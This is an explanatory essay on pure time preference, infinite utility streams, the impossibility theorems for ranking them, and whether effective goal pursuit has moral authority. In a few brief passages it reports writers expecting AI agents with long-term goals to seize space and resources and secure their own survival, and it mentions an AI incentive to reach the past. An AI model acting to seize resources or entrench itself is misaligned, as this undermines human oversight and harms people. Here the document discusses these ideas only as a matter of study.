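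A commenter on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, used a related distinction to argue that discounting is compatible with treating times alike. Under the weak principle of time invariance, a life one year from now matters as much to an agent today as a life one year later will matter to it a century from now. Under the strong principle, a life one year from now matters as much to it today as a life 101 years from now. Written with V_t for the value that the agent assigns at time t, the two principles are:

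- weak: V_t(life at t + 1) = V_(t+100)(life at t + 101);
- strong: V_t(life at t + 1) = V_t(life at t + 101).

The commenter accepted the weak principle, rejected the strong one, and accused Yudkowsky of assuming the strong one without argument. An agent with β = 0.95 satisfies the weak principle because it gives a life one year away a weight of 0.95 whether the year is 2027 or 2127. It violates the strong principle because it gives a life 101 years away a weight of only about 0.006.

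The commenter also claimed that invariance forces discounting to be exponential. This does not follow from the weak principle alone, because the hyperbolic agent in the table also satisfies it. That agent gives a weight of one half to anything a year away, whatever the current date. Discounting has to be exponential only if the agent's plans must also stay consistent over time.

| How the agent weighs times | Weak invariance | Consistent plans | Strong invariance |
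|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolically, by delay | Yes | No | No |
| 2031 always at half the weight of 2030 | No | Yes | No |
| Exponentially, β = 0.95 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equally, β = 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anyone arguing that rationality requires β = 1 must therefore defend the strong principle itself. That principle is almost the same as the conclusion, so it is hard to defend without appealing again to Sidgwick's claim that a difference in time is never a reason.

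### Can reason criticise the goal?

David Hume held that reason helps people to achieve their ends but does not set those ends. On this view, pure time preference can be part of what an agent wants. The agent that discounts at 5 per cent wants gold soon, and mining at once is the best way to get it. To stop discounting, the agent would have to want something else. Means-end reasoning gives it no grounds for that change, just as it gives the lawn-keeper no grounds to prefer roses.

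Tyler, who expected agents with long-term goals to seize space and resources, accepted this point in a LessWrong discussion. He said that agents can have any utility function, including one that discounts, without having to justify it. He objected to building a discount into a machine on the practical grounds that it would handicap the agent. Mortality and uncertainty already give an agent reasons to favour the near future, and those reasons weaken as it becomes safer and better at prediction, but a built-in discount would remain.

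In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel opposed the Humean view that reasons come only from present desires. According to MacIntosh's *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (2001), Nagel thought this view implied that a person could have reason to prepare for something they know they will later have reason not to do, or have no reason now to prepare for something they know they will want. Nagel found this absurd and concluded that reasons must be timeless.

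MacIntosh replies that an agent's present values limit which values it can rationally acquire. An agent that gave up a value would usually achieve less of it, so it usually has reason to keep it. One exception is a prisoner who cares only about a shorter sentence, but whom others will help only if he comes to care about keeping agreements for its own sake. His present aim gives him reason to change his aims. MacIntosh concludes that a rational agent's earlier and later values can conflict only in limited ways, and that none of the remaining conflicts justifies an absurd choice.

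Nagel's examples concern changing desires, not discounting. An agent with a fixed goal and a constant discount rate will never prepare for something it expects to reject, because its present and later selves agree about every choice still open to them. Nagel's criticism applies better to the violinist who expects to prefer gardening at fifty, although she does not discount at all. If Nagel is right, she should give weight now to her future gardening, which β = 1 alone does not require.

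Richard Brandt held that a person acts to satisfy a future desire only if they have a present desire to do so. Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, gives the example of someone who wants now to be in bed at nine this evening, but knows that at nine they will want just as much to watch *Star Trek*. Brandt thought that the idea of going to bed motivates the person now in a way that the idea of watching does not. Both satisfactions would come at nine, so delay does not explain the difference in motivation. Piper objects that Brandt often writes as though a belief about a future desire could motivate by itself, which his official view rules out.

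Giving weight to all of a person's desires can also lead away from any goal the person actually has. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) considers a man who achieves everything he wanted in his youth and looks back on it with disgust in old age. Bricker judges the man's prudence by combining his past, present and future preferences into a single timeless ranking, which may not match what he wanted at any one time. Bricker leaves open whether it is rational to follow this ranking. An agent that followed it would often fail to do what best achieves its present goal, so Bricker's kind of prudence cannot support the effectiveness rule.

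### Weakening connections to a later self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit offered a reason to discount that does not rest on time alone. He distinguished two relations between a person now and the same person later. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as memories, intentions and character traits, and usually weakens over the years. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness and can hold across a whole life. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being eight and still be psychologically continuous with her eight-year-old self, because strong connections link each year of her life to the next.

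Parfit suggested that connectedness is one reason people care about their own futures. If so, someone may reasonably care less about a future self who will share few of their memories and aims. But he thought that if a later self is in some ways like another person, recklessly harming that self, for instance by starting to smoke when young, may be morally wrong even if it is not irrational.

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers this roughly the best justification of discounting. But he argues that its standard version, which treats both continuity and connectedness as reasons for concern, supports only a form of discounting that others can exploit.

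A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose continuity contributes a constant 0.5 to a person's concern, and connectedness contributes another 0.5 that shrinks by a tenth each year, so that D(τ) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^τ. The person can have 100 units of well-being in year 20 or 103 in year 21. Today these are worth about 56.1 and 57.1, so the person plans to wait. In year 20 they are worth 100 and 97.85, so the person takes the 100. The preference reverses because the sum of the two parts does not fall at a constant rate, even though each part does (at a rate of zero for continuity).

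A defender of discounting could ignore continuity and count only connectedness. The result would be consistent if connectedness faded by the same proportion every year, but people change unevenly, often more between fifteen and twenty-five than between fifty and sixty. A critic could count only continuity, and then a person's concern for their future need not decline at all.

Even a successful version of the argument would not justify pure time preference. Someone who sleeps for fifty years and wakes with the same memories, plans and character is as closely connected to the person who wakes then as to one who might have woken the next day. The argument therefore gives the sleeper no reason to care less about what happens after the delay. It also applies only to goals that concern the agent's own life. The lighthouse keeper wants the lamp to burn, and an unlit night frustrates that goal just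 as much if the keeper's personality has changed.

### Discounting other people's futures

Yudkowsky's 2008 objection to discounting was mainly about other people. His post *Against Discount Rates*, which MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Against Discount Rates* dates to 21 January that year, accepts discounting for inflation, opportunity cost and the risk of catastrophe. It rejects the idea that clean water for a poor family in 2008 is in itself 5 per cent more important than clean water for a similar family in 2009. He compared that idea to racial discrimination.

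He then worked out what such a rate implies over long periods. If the weight of a life is multiplied by 0.95 for each year of delay, sparing one person from torture today is worth the torture of 168 people a century later. Over the 408 years from 1600 to 2008, one life comes to outweigh 1,226,786,652. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone unwilling to burn that many people alive in 2008 to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600 does not really have a 5 per cent rate. (With δ = 5 per cent and β = 1/1.05, the figure would be about 440 million, which hardly helps the discounter.)

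The example requires someone in 2008 to care more about 1600 than about their own time. A person who cared most about the present, and less about both the past and the future, could reject this and still discount the future at 5 per cent a year. The argument is stronger if the choice is made in 1600. Someone then with this discount rate would have saved Bruno even if more than a billion people died in 2008 as a result, and those people would have had good grounds for complaint.

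Yudkowsky also reported an argument from Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI, that an artificial agent with a 5 per cent discount rate would have an almost unlimited incentive to seek a way into the past, where each benefit would count for much more. A commenter replied that an agent without pure time preference might have the same incentive, because resources sent back in time could grow for longer.

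The economist Robin Hanson replied that people don't need a time machine to benefit their ancestors. Many of the dead wanted later generations to remember and revere them, and the living could do so but mostly don't. Hanson inferred that people don't care much about their ancestors, and that different generations have conflicting preferences. He proposed deals across time, in which people today invest for the future and later generations agree to honour them in return.

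Hanson's observation is evidence about what people want, but a defender of neutrality can reply that they ought to want something else. His deals are also hard to enforce, because one side will be dead when the other has to keep its part. William of Wykeham, a fourteenth-century bishop, endowed a college that was to pray for his soul, and by one modern fellow's account the prayers have fallen to two a year.

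Yudkowsky's moral argument applies only to some goals. It appeals to the equal importance of people who live at different times, which is irrelevant to an agent that wants only gold. Someone who accepts the argument has a reason not to discount other people's well-being, but may still discount personal pleasures or the height of a lawn.

Some philosophers defend discounting even in morality. Lloyd (2021) argues in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save people. He acknowledges that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss this view out of hand.

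*The only ethical argument for positive δ* (Mogensen, 2022) considers a discount for kinship, on the grounds that people may be partial to the generations closest to them. If relatedness halves with each generation and a generation lasts thirty years, the weight on each descendant falls by about 2.3 per cent a year. A family's total concern need not fall, because the number of descendants may double as their relatedness halves. Parfit had objected that the weight should stop falling before it reaches zero, since people owe something even to strangers, and that the discount should not excuse inflicting serious harm. Mogensen answers these objections but finds other limitations, most of which he thinks disappear when the global community decides together, as it does about climate change.

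Sung (2025), in *Time Bias and Altruism*, argues that near bias, whether or not it is rational, creates moral pressure to give to charity money that would otherwise go into long-term savings. Suppose a woman discounts her own future well-being at 3 per cent a year and gives a stranger's present well-being half the weight of her own. Her well-being more than about 23 years from now then matters less to her than the stranger's does today. If a pound would do the stranger as much good now as it would do her after that point, she has reason to give it away rather than put it in her pension.

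## Is there always a best plan when no time is discounted?

The effectiveness rule requires an agent to find the plan that best achieves its goal, but sometimes there is no such plan. *Optimization and Beyond* qualifies the usual principle of rational choice by saying that agents ought to choose the best option when there is one. If the future has a last year and the agent has a finite list of plans, at least one plan has the highest total goal satisfaction. In an endless future, every good plan may have an infinite total, so the totals cannot rank them. Or the agent may be able to compare any two plans, but there is always a better plan than the one it is considering.

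### When totals are infinite

Suppose a lighthouse could stand for ever. If the lamp burns every year, the keeper's total satisfaction is 1 + 1 + 1 + …. If it burns every other year, the total is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + …. The keeper would prefer the lamp to burn every year, but both totals are infinite, so they don't rank the plans. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, the totals are 10 and about 5.3, and the first plan is better. Any β below 1 gives a finite total as long as yearly satisfaction stays within fixed limits.

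Some endless sums have no total. If good and bad years alternate, as in 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, the running total moves between 1 and 0 forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) concludes that if no available plan has a finite total, the instruction to maximise the total is meaningless.

Economists often compare running totals instead. As *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems* (2008) explains, the overtaking criterion replaces a comparison of infinite sums with a comparison of finite ones. Write S_T(x) for the total of stream x from year 0 to year T. Stream x is better than stream y if there is some year N such that

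S_T(x) > S_T(y) for every T ≥ N.

For example, x = 0, 2, 2, 2, … is better than y = 1, 1, 1, 1, …. The running totals are 0, 2, 4, 6, … for x and 1, 2, 3, 4, … for y, so x is ahead from the third total onwards.

Now let x = 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and y = 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …. The running totals of x are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, … and those of y are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, …. The total for x minus the total for y alternates between +1 and −1 forever. Neither stream stays ahead, so the overtaking criterion does not rank them.

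Another method is to divide each running total by the number of years so far and find the value the result approaches, called the long-run average. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) is about this method. The lamp that burns every year averages 1 and the lamp that burns every other year averages ½, so the keeper correctly prefers the first.

The long-run average fails when the running average never settles. Suppose a lamp burns for 1 year, is dark for 2, burns for 4, is dark for 8, and so on. Its running average keeps swinging between about ⅓ and ⅔, so the method cannot compare it with a lamp that burns for half of every year.

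| Stream x | Stream y | Overtaking | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2, 2, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | x is better | x is better |
| 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … | No ranking | Equal |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | x is better | Equal |
| 1 and 0 in spells of doubling length | ½ every year | No ranking | No ranking |

The third row points to a more serious fault, which is that the long-run average ignores whatever happens in any finite period. A lamp that is dark for a million years and then burns for ever ties with one that never goes out. An agent that used only this method would accept a million bad years for the slightest permanent improvement afterwards, and would be indifferent to a million bad years that brought no improvement.

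### Ramsey's shortfall from Bliss

Ramsey wanted to avoid infinite totals without discounting. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he assumed that economic causes could raise a community's rate of enjoyment only up to some finite limit. He called the highest obtainable rate Bliss, or B, and measured how far each plan falls short of it:

shortfall = (B − U(0)) + (B − U(1)) + (B − U(2)) + …,

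where U(t) is enjoyment in year t. (Ramsey treated time as continuous, but yearly steps show the idea.) The best plan has the smallest shortfall.

Suppose Bliss is 10 units a year. One plan yields 8, 9, 10, 10, … and another yields 5, 10, 10, 10, …. Both have infinite totals, but their total shortfalls from Bliss are 3 and 5, so the first plan is better by 2 units. The overtaking criterion gives the same answer, because the first plan's running total is 2 units ahead from the second year onwards.

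Ramsey's rule for saving follows from this, by an argument that he credits to John Maynard Keynes. Suppose the community saves z pounds a year. If it saves £1 less, it reaches every later position 1/z of a year late, and loses (B − U)/z units of enjoyment through the delay. At the best rate of saving, this loss equals the enjoyment gained by spending the extra pound. The amount saved, multiplied by the enjoyment from one more pound spent, must therefore equal B − U, the distance from Bliss. The rule can require a high rate of saving. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with an income of £500 saves about £300.

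The device works only if some plan has a finite total shortfall, which requires enjoyment to approach Bliss fast enough. Yearly shortfalls of 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16, … add up to about 1.64, but shortfalls of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … have an infinite sum even though they also shrink towards zero. An agent that wants as many trees as possible, with no limit on how many it could grow, has no Bliss from which to measure a shortfall.

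### What the impossibility theorems prove

Economists have looked for a method that ranks all endless streams, and most of their results are negative. The theorems use two conditions. Anonymity, which *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) traces to Peter Diamond, who was following Ramsey, requires an agent to be indifferent between two streams if swapping the satisfaction levels at two times turns one into the other. The Pareto condition says that a stream is better overall if it is better at some time and worse at none. An agent with an undiscounted goal, for which more satisfaction is always better, should accept both.

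Diamond's *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) adds two assumptions and shows that no ranking meets all the conditions. The first is that the agent can rank every pair of streams consistently. The second is that its ranking is continuous, which means that a small enough change in every year at once never reverses a strict preference.

In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped the continuity assumption and assumed instead that the agent scores each stream with a real number, higher for better streams. They proved that no such scoring satisfies both anonymity and Pareto, even if each year has only two possible levels, such as 0 and 1.

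One proof of this begins by listing all the fractions between 0 and 1 and assigning one to each year. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x_r be the stream that has a 1 in every year whose fraction is below r and a 0 in every other year. Let y_r be the same stream with one 0 changed to a 1. By Pareto, y_r scores higher than x_r, so there is a gap between their scores on the number line.

Now take a larger number s. The stream x_s has all the 1s of x_r and endlessly many more, since endlessly many fractions lie between r and s. If x_s has a 0 in the year of y_r's extra 1, anonymity lets us move that 1 to one of the additional years without changing y_r's score. Then x_s is at least as good as y_r in every year and better in some, so x_s scores higher. The whole gap for s therefore lies above the gap for r, and the gaps for different numbers never overlap. This means we can pick a different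 fraction from each gap. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so these scores cannot exist.

Diamond's result also follows from Basu and Mitra's. If a ranking is continuous and satisfies Pareto, every stream is exactly as good as some stream with the same level in every year. That level could serve as the stream's score, but Basu and Mitra showed that no score can both satisfy Pareto and treat all years equally.

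An agent might rank streams without scoring them. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying anonymity and Pareto exist, but William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) proved that nobody can describe one explicitly. Their results assume that the ranking is complete, but not that it is continuous or can be represented by scores. Lauwers showed that any such ranking would yield a non-Ramsey set. This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. Mathematicians need the axiom of choice to prove that such a collection exists, and this axiom allows certain selections without giving any rule for making them.

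An agent that treats all times equally and always prefers more satisfaction cannot maximise a real-valued utility function over all endless histories, because no such function can represent its preferences. It can still choose well when it can compare all the plans available to it, for example by the overtaking criterion.

Basu and Mitra show in *Possibility Theorems for Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams Equitably* that scores become possible in several ways if one relaxes Pareto or restricts the streams. For instance, if yearly satisfaction is always a non-negative whole number, and a stream must score higher only when it is better in every year, then the lowest level in the stream works as a score. This score fails if satisfaction can take any value from 0 to 1. The stream 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … is better in every year than 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8, …, but both get arbitrarily close to zero.

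Weak Pareto requires a stream to score higher than another if it is better in every year. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) gives a scoring rule that treats all times equally and satisfies a close relative of this condition. Even full weak Pareto would do little for an agent that wants more goal satisfaction, since it doesn't require the agent to prefer a stream with a billion better years if one year is the same.

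*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead scores streams with hyperreal numbers, which obey the usual rules of arithmetic but include numbers greater than every real number. If a lamp that burns every year has the infinite total ω, the same lamp with one dark year has ω − 1, and a lamp that burns every other year has about half of ω. Basu and Mitra's theorem covers only real-number scores, so it does not exclude these. But Lauwers's theorem still applies, so if the scores rank every pair of streams and satisfy anonymity and Pareto, nobody can specify the ranking completely.

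Under the hyperreal approach, swapping a finite number of years never changes a stream's value, but rearranging infinitely many years can. By Pareto, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … is better than 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. But each stream contains infinitely many 1s and 0s, so some rearrangement of the years turns one into the other. An agent that ignored all rearrangements would have to treat the two as equally good. Similarly, delaying 1, 1, 1, … by a year gives 0, 1, 1, 1, …, which is worse by Pareto, so an agent that gives all times equal weight still has a reason not to postpone an endless good. *Evaluating the Infinite* accepts as unavoidable that some infinite rearrangements and delays change a stream's value.

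### When every plan has a better rival

A cake gives a simpler case, in which the agent can compare the plans it is considering. An agent has one cake that never goes stale, and in each period its satisfaction is the square root of the amount it eats. If it divides the cake equally over T periods, it eats 1/T each time and gets

T × √(1/T) = √T.

| Periods | Eaten in each | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
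| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 100 |

Splitting the cake equally over more periods is always better, so no equal split is best. Dividing it equally over endless time doesn't work either, because the amount eaten in each period shrinks towards zero as T grows, and an agent that eats nothing in every period gets no satisfaction.

Uneven plans do not solve the problem, though some do better than every equal split. The agent could eat about 0.61 of the cake in period 1, a quarter of that first amount in period 2, a ninth of it in period 3, and so on. Its satisfactions in successive periods are then proportional to 1, ½, ⅓, …, and their total is infinite. But splitting the cake for periods 1 and 2 equally between them would raise the agent's satisfaction over those two periods from about 1.17 to 1.23 and leave every later period unchanged.

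The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the general argument to the mathematician David Gale. Whenever two periods have unequal shares of a finite cake, making them equal is an improvement. But the only plan that gives every period the same share for ever is to eat nothing, which is the worst plan, so no plan is best.

An agent that discounts does have a best plan. With β = 0.9, it eats 19 per cent of the remaining cake in each period, for a discounted total of about 2.3. As β approaches 1, the first slice shrinks towards zero.

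Problems with no final period sometimes have a best plan even without discounting. In *Treating the Future Equally*, Cai and Nitta find the best plan for a finite number of periods and take its limit as that number grows. They prove that this limit is optimal by the overtaking criterion under two fairly general conditions. The cake problem must break at least one of these conditions, because the method leads to eating nothing in that case.

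In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock described a bottle of wine that gets better for ever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes him asking when we should drink it. Whenever the owner opens the bottle, a later date would have been better, but if the owner always waits, nobody ever drinks the wine. Unlike the cake, the wine gives satisfaction only once, so the problem doesn't involve an infinite total.

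Discounting, which means setting β below 1, guarantees the owner a best date to drink the wine only if its quality grows slowly enough. If the quality in year t is t units, an owner with β = 0.9 does best to drink it in year 9 or year 10, which tie. But if the quality grows by 15 per cent a year, waiting a year multiplies the wine's discounted value by 1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035, so this owner will also wait for ever.

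### Good steps that lead to a bad result

With the wine, a series of reasonable delays ends in getting nothing. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe worse cases. In one, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. A day in Heaven counts as +1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0. The deal is worth +1, so the man accepts. The next evening God offers two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, which again adds 1 to his total. He accepts every such offer and spends eternity in Hell.

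This trap depends on the man giving equal weight to all times. If he discounted by 1 per cent a day and judged each offer as though it were the last, he would accept twenty offers, refuse the twenty-first and leave for his forty days in Heaven. But he could also avoid the trap without discounting. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that his mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

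Their main example avoids that mistake. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking piece 1 is better than leaving it. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple and still stays. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway, so she may as well have the extra piece. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

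Arntzenius and colleagues argue that if Eve makes all her choices at once, she should choose a combination with a good result, such as a million pieces, even though a million and one would be better. Rationality does not require her to take each piece merely because taking it beats leaving it. If she chooses one piece at a time, cannot commit herself and is sure that no choice affects the later ones, they conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. They suppose that she chooses faster and faster and finishes within an hour, so the weight she gives to later years makes no difference.

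In the procrastination paradox, by contrast, any agent can get the best result by pressing a button. Each agent in an endless line has a chance to press it, and each gets 1 unit of satisfaction if it or any later agent does so. But suppose that each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Each agent trusts the next one's proofs, so it reasons that the next agent will either press the button or have proved that a later one will. Either way, somebody will press it, so the agent does nothing. All the agents reason this way, and nobody presses the button.

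The proofs lead each agent to a false belief. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem about this kind of trust by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every mathematical theory in an endless series includes ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, then none of the theories is true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, … They can hold only in a system with extra, "nonstandard" numbers beyond these. Roughly, the agents can prove that someone will press the button at some time, but nobody presses it on any ordinary date. The paradox came up in research on artificial agents that build successors and need to trust them. It does not arise if the line has a last agent, who cannot leave the task to anyone else.

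### How an agent could still choose

An agent with no best plan might satisfice, which means choosing a plan that is good enough. A contributor to AskPhilosophers defends this for a person who can have any amount they name, arguing that asking for less is not necessarily irrational just because asking for more would have been rational.

The reply is most convincing when satisfaction has a ceiling. If the wine's quality approaches 100 units but never reaches it, the owner can wait until it is worth 99 and lose less than 1 unit compared with any other date. Satisfaction from the cake has no ceiling, so an agent that divides it over 10,000 periods gets 100 units but could have had 200 by dividing it over 40,000. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that in such cases one should stop asking which choice is rational and only rank the choices as better or worse. An agent that accepts their advice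 knows that 40,000 periods are better than 10,000, but not how many to choose. Two agents with the same cake and the same goal could reasonably choose quite different plans, neither of which would maximise satisfaction.

If Eve can make a binding commitment to take exactly a million pieces, she stays in the Garden. But she still has to pick the number, and whichever she picks, the next one up would be better. The commitment must also be extremely reliable, because even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independent of the others, makes it practically certain that she will take infinitely many. Arntzenius and colleagues credit this point to Jamie Dreier.

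Arntzenius and colleagues hold that if Eve cannot bind herself, she is unlucky rather than irrational. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) objects to the principle behind this view, that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only when agents cannot bind themselves. He argues that the principle has surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory and that philosophers should reject it.

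*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* traces the trouble to a discontinuity at infinity, where each step improves the result but taking all the steps makes it far worse. The paper adds that a trader can exploit such agents repeatedly although their preferences have no obvious defect. If agents with reasonable preferences can lose money in this way, such losses do not by themselves prove irrationality, which weakens the case against the hyperbolic discounter who pays fees to reverse its own trades. The hyperbolic discounter, however, loses in a finite series of trades.

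One might reply that nobody faces an endless future. According to *On infinite ethics*, current science suggests that the speed of light and the growth of entropy limit anyone to finite effects. If exactly 10,000 periods remain, the best plan is to divide the cake equally among them. Likewise, an apple in a finite universe has finitely many pieces, and a finite line of agents has a last member.

However, the agent would need to be certain of this. *On infinite ethics* mentions speculative ways around the limits, such as creating new universes, which would probably require new science. If an agent assigns even a one-in-a-billion chance to an endless supply of satisfaction, every plan that preserves that chance has an infinite expected total. A planner who picks an end date also has to decide what to leave behind in case the world continues. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points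 out, the planner therefore has to consider what would happen after that date.

A goal can also concern the whole universe, including parts that the agent cannot affect. If the universe contains infinitely many people, their combined well-being may have no finite total, whatever the agent does. *Evaluating the Infinite* suggests that hyperreal numbers could help with this, but only after much more work. One obstacle is the complicated structure of space and time under relativity, which makes infinite regions harder to evaluate.

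A constant risk of extinction can make expected totals finite without pure time preference. If the world has a 0.99 chance of surviving each year, a lamp that burns until the end has an expected total of 100 years. With a survival chance of 0.999 per period, the agent with the cake should eat about 0.2 per cent of what remains each time, for an expected total of about 22 units. This agent has a best plan because its survival chance enters the formula in the same way as β.

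This solution works only if the risk stays above some minimum above zero for ever. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 per cent at first and then halves every year. The chance that the world never ends is about 98 per cent, so the lamp's expected total is infinite again. It is also infinite if the agent is unsure about the risk and gives some probability to its being zero or falling in this way. Even a constant risk is not enough if value grows too quickly. If the wine improves by 2 per cent a year and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, waiting another year always raises its expected value.

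Hollerith and Tyler expected agents with long-term goals to make themselves safe before doing much else. An agent that did this well enough could remove the danger that had kept its expected total finite. It would then have an excellent chance of lasting for ever, but if its goal were like the cake, there would be no best plan for using that time.

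## Does pursuing a goal effectively have any moral authority?

Even when an agent with an undiscounted goal has a best plan, that plan may be to do harm. A torturer who follows the effectiveness rule will torture more efficiently and for longer than one who doesn't.

Suppose a tormentor can either attack his rival now, causing 10 units of suffering before the rival escapes, or spend five years building a hidden prison and then cause 2 units a year for twenty years. If he discounts heavily, with a yearly discount factor of β = 0.8, the prison is worth about 3.2 units to him, so he attacks at once. If he weighs all years equally, the prison is worth 40 units, so he builds it and the rival suffers four times as much.

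The rule applies to every goal, good or bad. A defender might reply that most people have decent goals, and that the world would improve if they pursued them more effectively. This may be true, but it makes the rule good advice only for people whose goals are good.

The defender could also say that the rule only assesses plans relative to goals. Kelley, in *Cognitive Naturalism in Metaethics*, suggests that claims such as "this is a good carving knife" and "this is a good method of torture for extracting information" can be understood in this way. Each is true if the thing serves the relevant interest, and neither settles what anyone ought to do overall. Kant made a similar point in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), writing that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are equally good for achieving their purposes. Read this way, the effectiveness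 rule doesn't endorse the prison, but it is no longer an ethic because it doesn't tell agents what they ought to do overall.

Smith's *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?* distinguishes two standpoints for assessing conduct. From the standpoint of reason, people ask how well an agent forms its beliefs and satisfies its desires. A fish does badly by this standard if it swims somewhere because it wrongly believes there is food there. From the standpoint of morality, people assess only agents that can understand what they do to others, so a shark that bites a swimmer does nothing morally wrong. A tormentor who understands what he is doing to his victim does act wrongly. He may also have true beliefs, good evidence, self-control and a plan that fits his desires, and so do well by the ordinary standards of reason. Unless reason also rules out some desires, he is acting rationally even though he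 is acting immorally.

### Take the means or drop the end

Much of the effectiveness rule's appeal comes from the instrumental principle, which requires agents to take the necessary means to their ends. Suppose a woman intends to kill her aunt. She believes she will succeed only if she intends to put cyanide in the tea, but she doesn't intend to. Her attitudes don't fit together, and philosophers disagree about what the principle requires of her.

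Write E for her intention to kill, B for her belief about the cyanide, M for her intention to use it, and O for "she ought to make it the case that". The principle has two readings:

- narrow scope: if E and B, then O(M);
- wide scope: O(if E and B, then M).

On the narrow reading, someone who intends to commit murder and believes she must use cyanide to do it ought to intend to use the cyanide. This is bootstrapping, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* describes as getting reasons for further immoral attitudes merely from having an immoral one. It would mean people could give themselves a reason to commit murder by deciding to commit it.

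The wide reading, which John Broome did much to develop, does not have this result. The "ought" covers the whole combination of attitudes, so the woman can comply by giving up the murder.

| What the woman does next | Are her attitudes coherent? | What happens to the aunt? |
|---|---|---|
| Forms the intention to use cyanide | Yes | She probably dies |
| Gives up the murder | Yes | She lives |
| Stops believing that she needs cyanide | Yes | It depends on what the woman tries instead |
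| Changes nothing | No | She lives, if the belief is true |

An incoherent poisoner is much better for the aunt than one who follows through. The wide reading also treats the three coherent responses alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, critics object that giving up a belief merely because it is inconvenient seems less rational than the other two.

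*A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* describes a way to keep the narrow reading without endorsing the murder. Using cyanide can be correct by the standard of instrumental rationality, just as a move can be correct in a game, without being what the woman ought to do. She ought to use it only if she ought to want her aunt dead.

The wide reading faces a harder case when the woman cannot give up either her intention or her belief. Then she can comply only by intending to use the cyanide. If people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, she ought to intend to poison her aunt. This case matters for maximising agents because they usually have reason to protect their present goals. If a tormentor protected his goal so well that he could never abandon it, he could be coherent only in harmful ways.

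One reply is that even when someone ought to achieve an end, it does not always follow that they ought to take the necessary means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission. But he is very unlikely to write the review even if he accepts, so perhaps he ought to decline.

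In another reply, Michael Bratman argues that people have reason to be coherent because coherence is part of governing oneself, and that someone who cannot revise an end does not govern herself in that part of her life. The reason therefore lapses when the end is fixed. John Brunero objects that the woman might not know that her intention is fixed. She could deliberate carefully, decide to go ahead and seem to govern herself as well as anyone does. She would then again have some reason to use the poison.

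Even if the instrumental principle has authority, it requires much less than the effectiveness rule. It covers only means that an agent believes it must intend now. Someone who intends to go to Alaska can coherently refuse to fly if a ship also goes there, and a new doctoral student need not yet intend to file the final paperwork. The effectiveness rule requires the best means. A lighthouse keeper who settles for 300 lit nights when 340 are possible breaks that rule, but his attitudes are incoherent only if he intends to get as many as he can. The instrumental principle also doesn't determine how much weight to give later nights.

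### Is there a reason to be coherent?

The wide reading describes what the muddled poisoner gets wrong, but it doesn't explain why she should care. In *Is rationality normative?*, Broome (2007) found no satisfactory argument that people have a reason to do something because rationality requires it. In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, a comment on the philosopher Joseph Raz, he described himself as agnostic about whether people necessarily have a reason to satisfy each requirement of rationality.

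Niko Kolodny is more sceptical. A reason to be coherent as such would have to bear on beliefs and intentions at once, but the reasons for each seem to differ in kind, since evidence supports a belief and the value of an action supports the intention to do it. A general habit of coherence might be useful, but that would not give someone a reason to exercise it every time. Kolodny doubts even that the habit is useful, because people can become coherent by changing the wrong attitude, as the poisoner does when she decides to use the cyanide.

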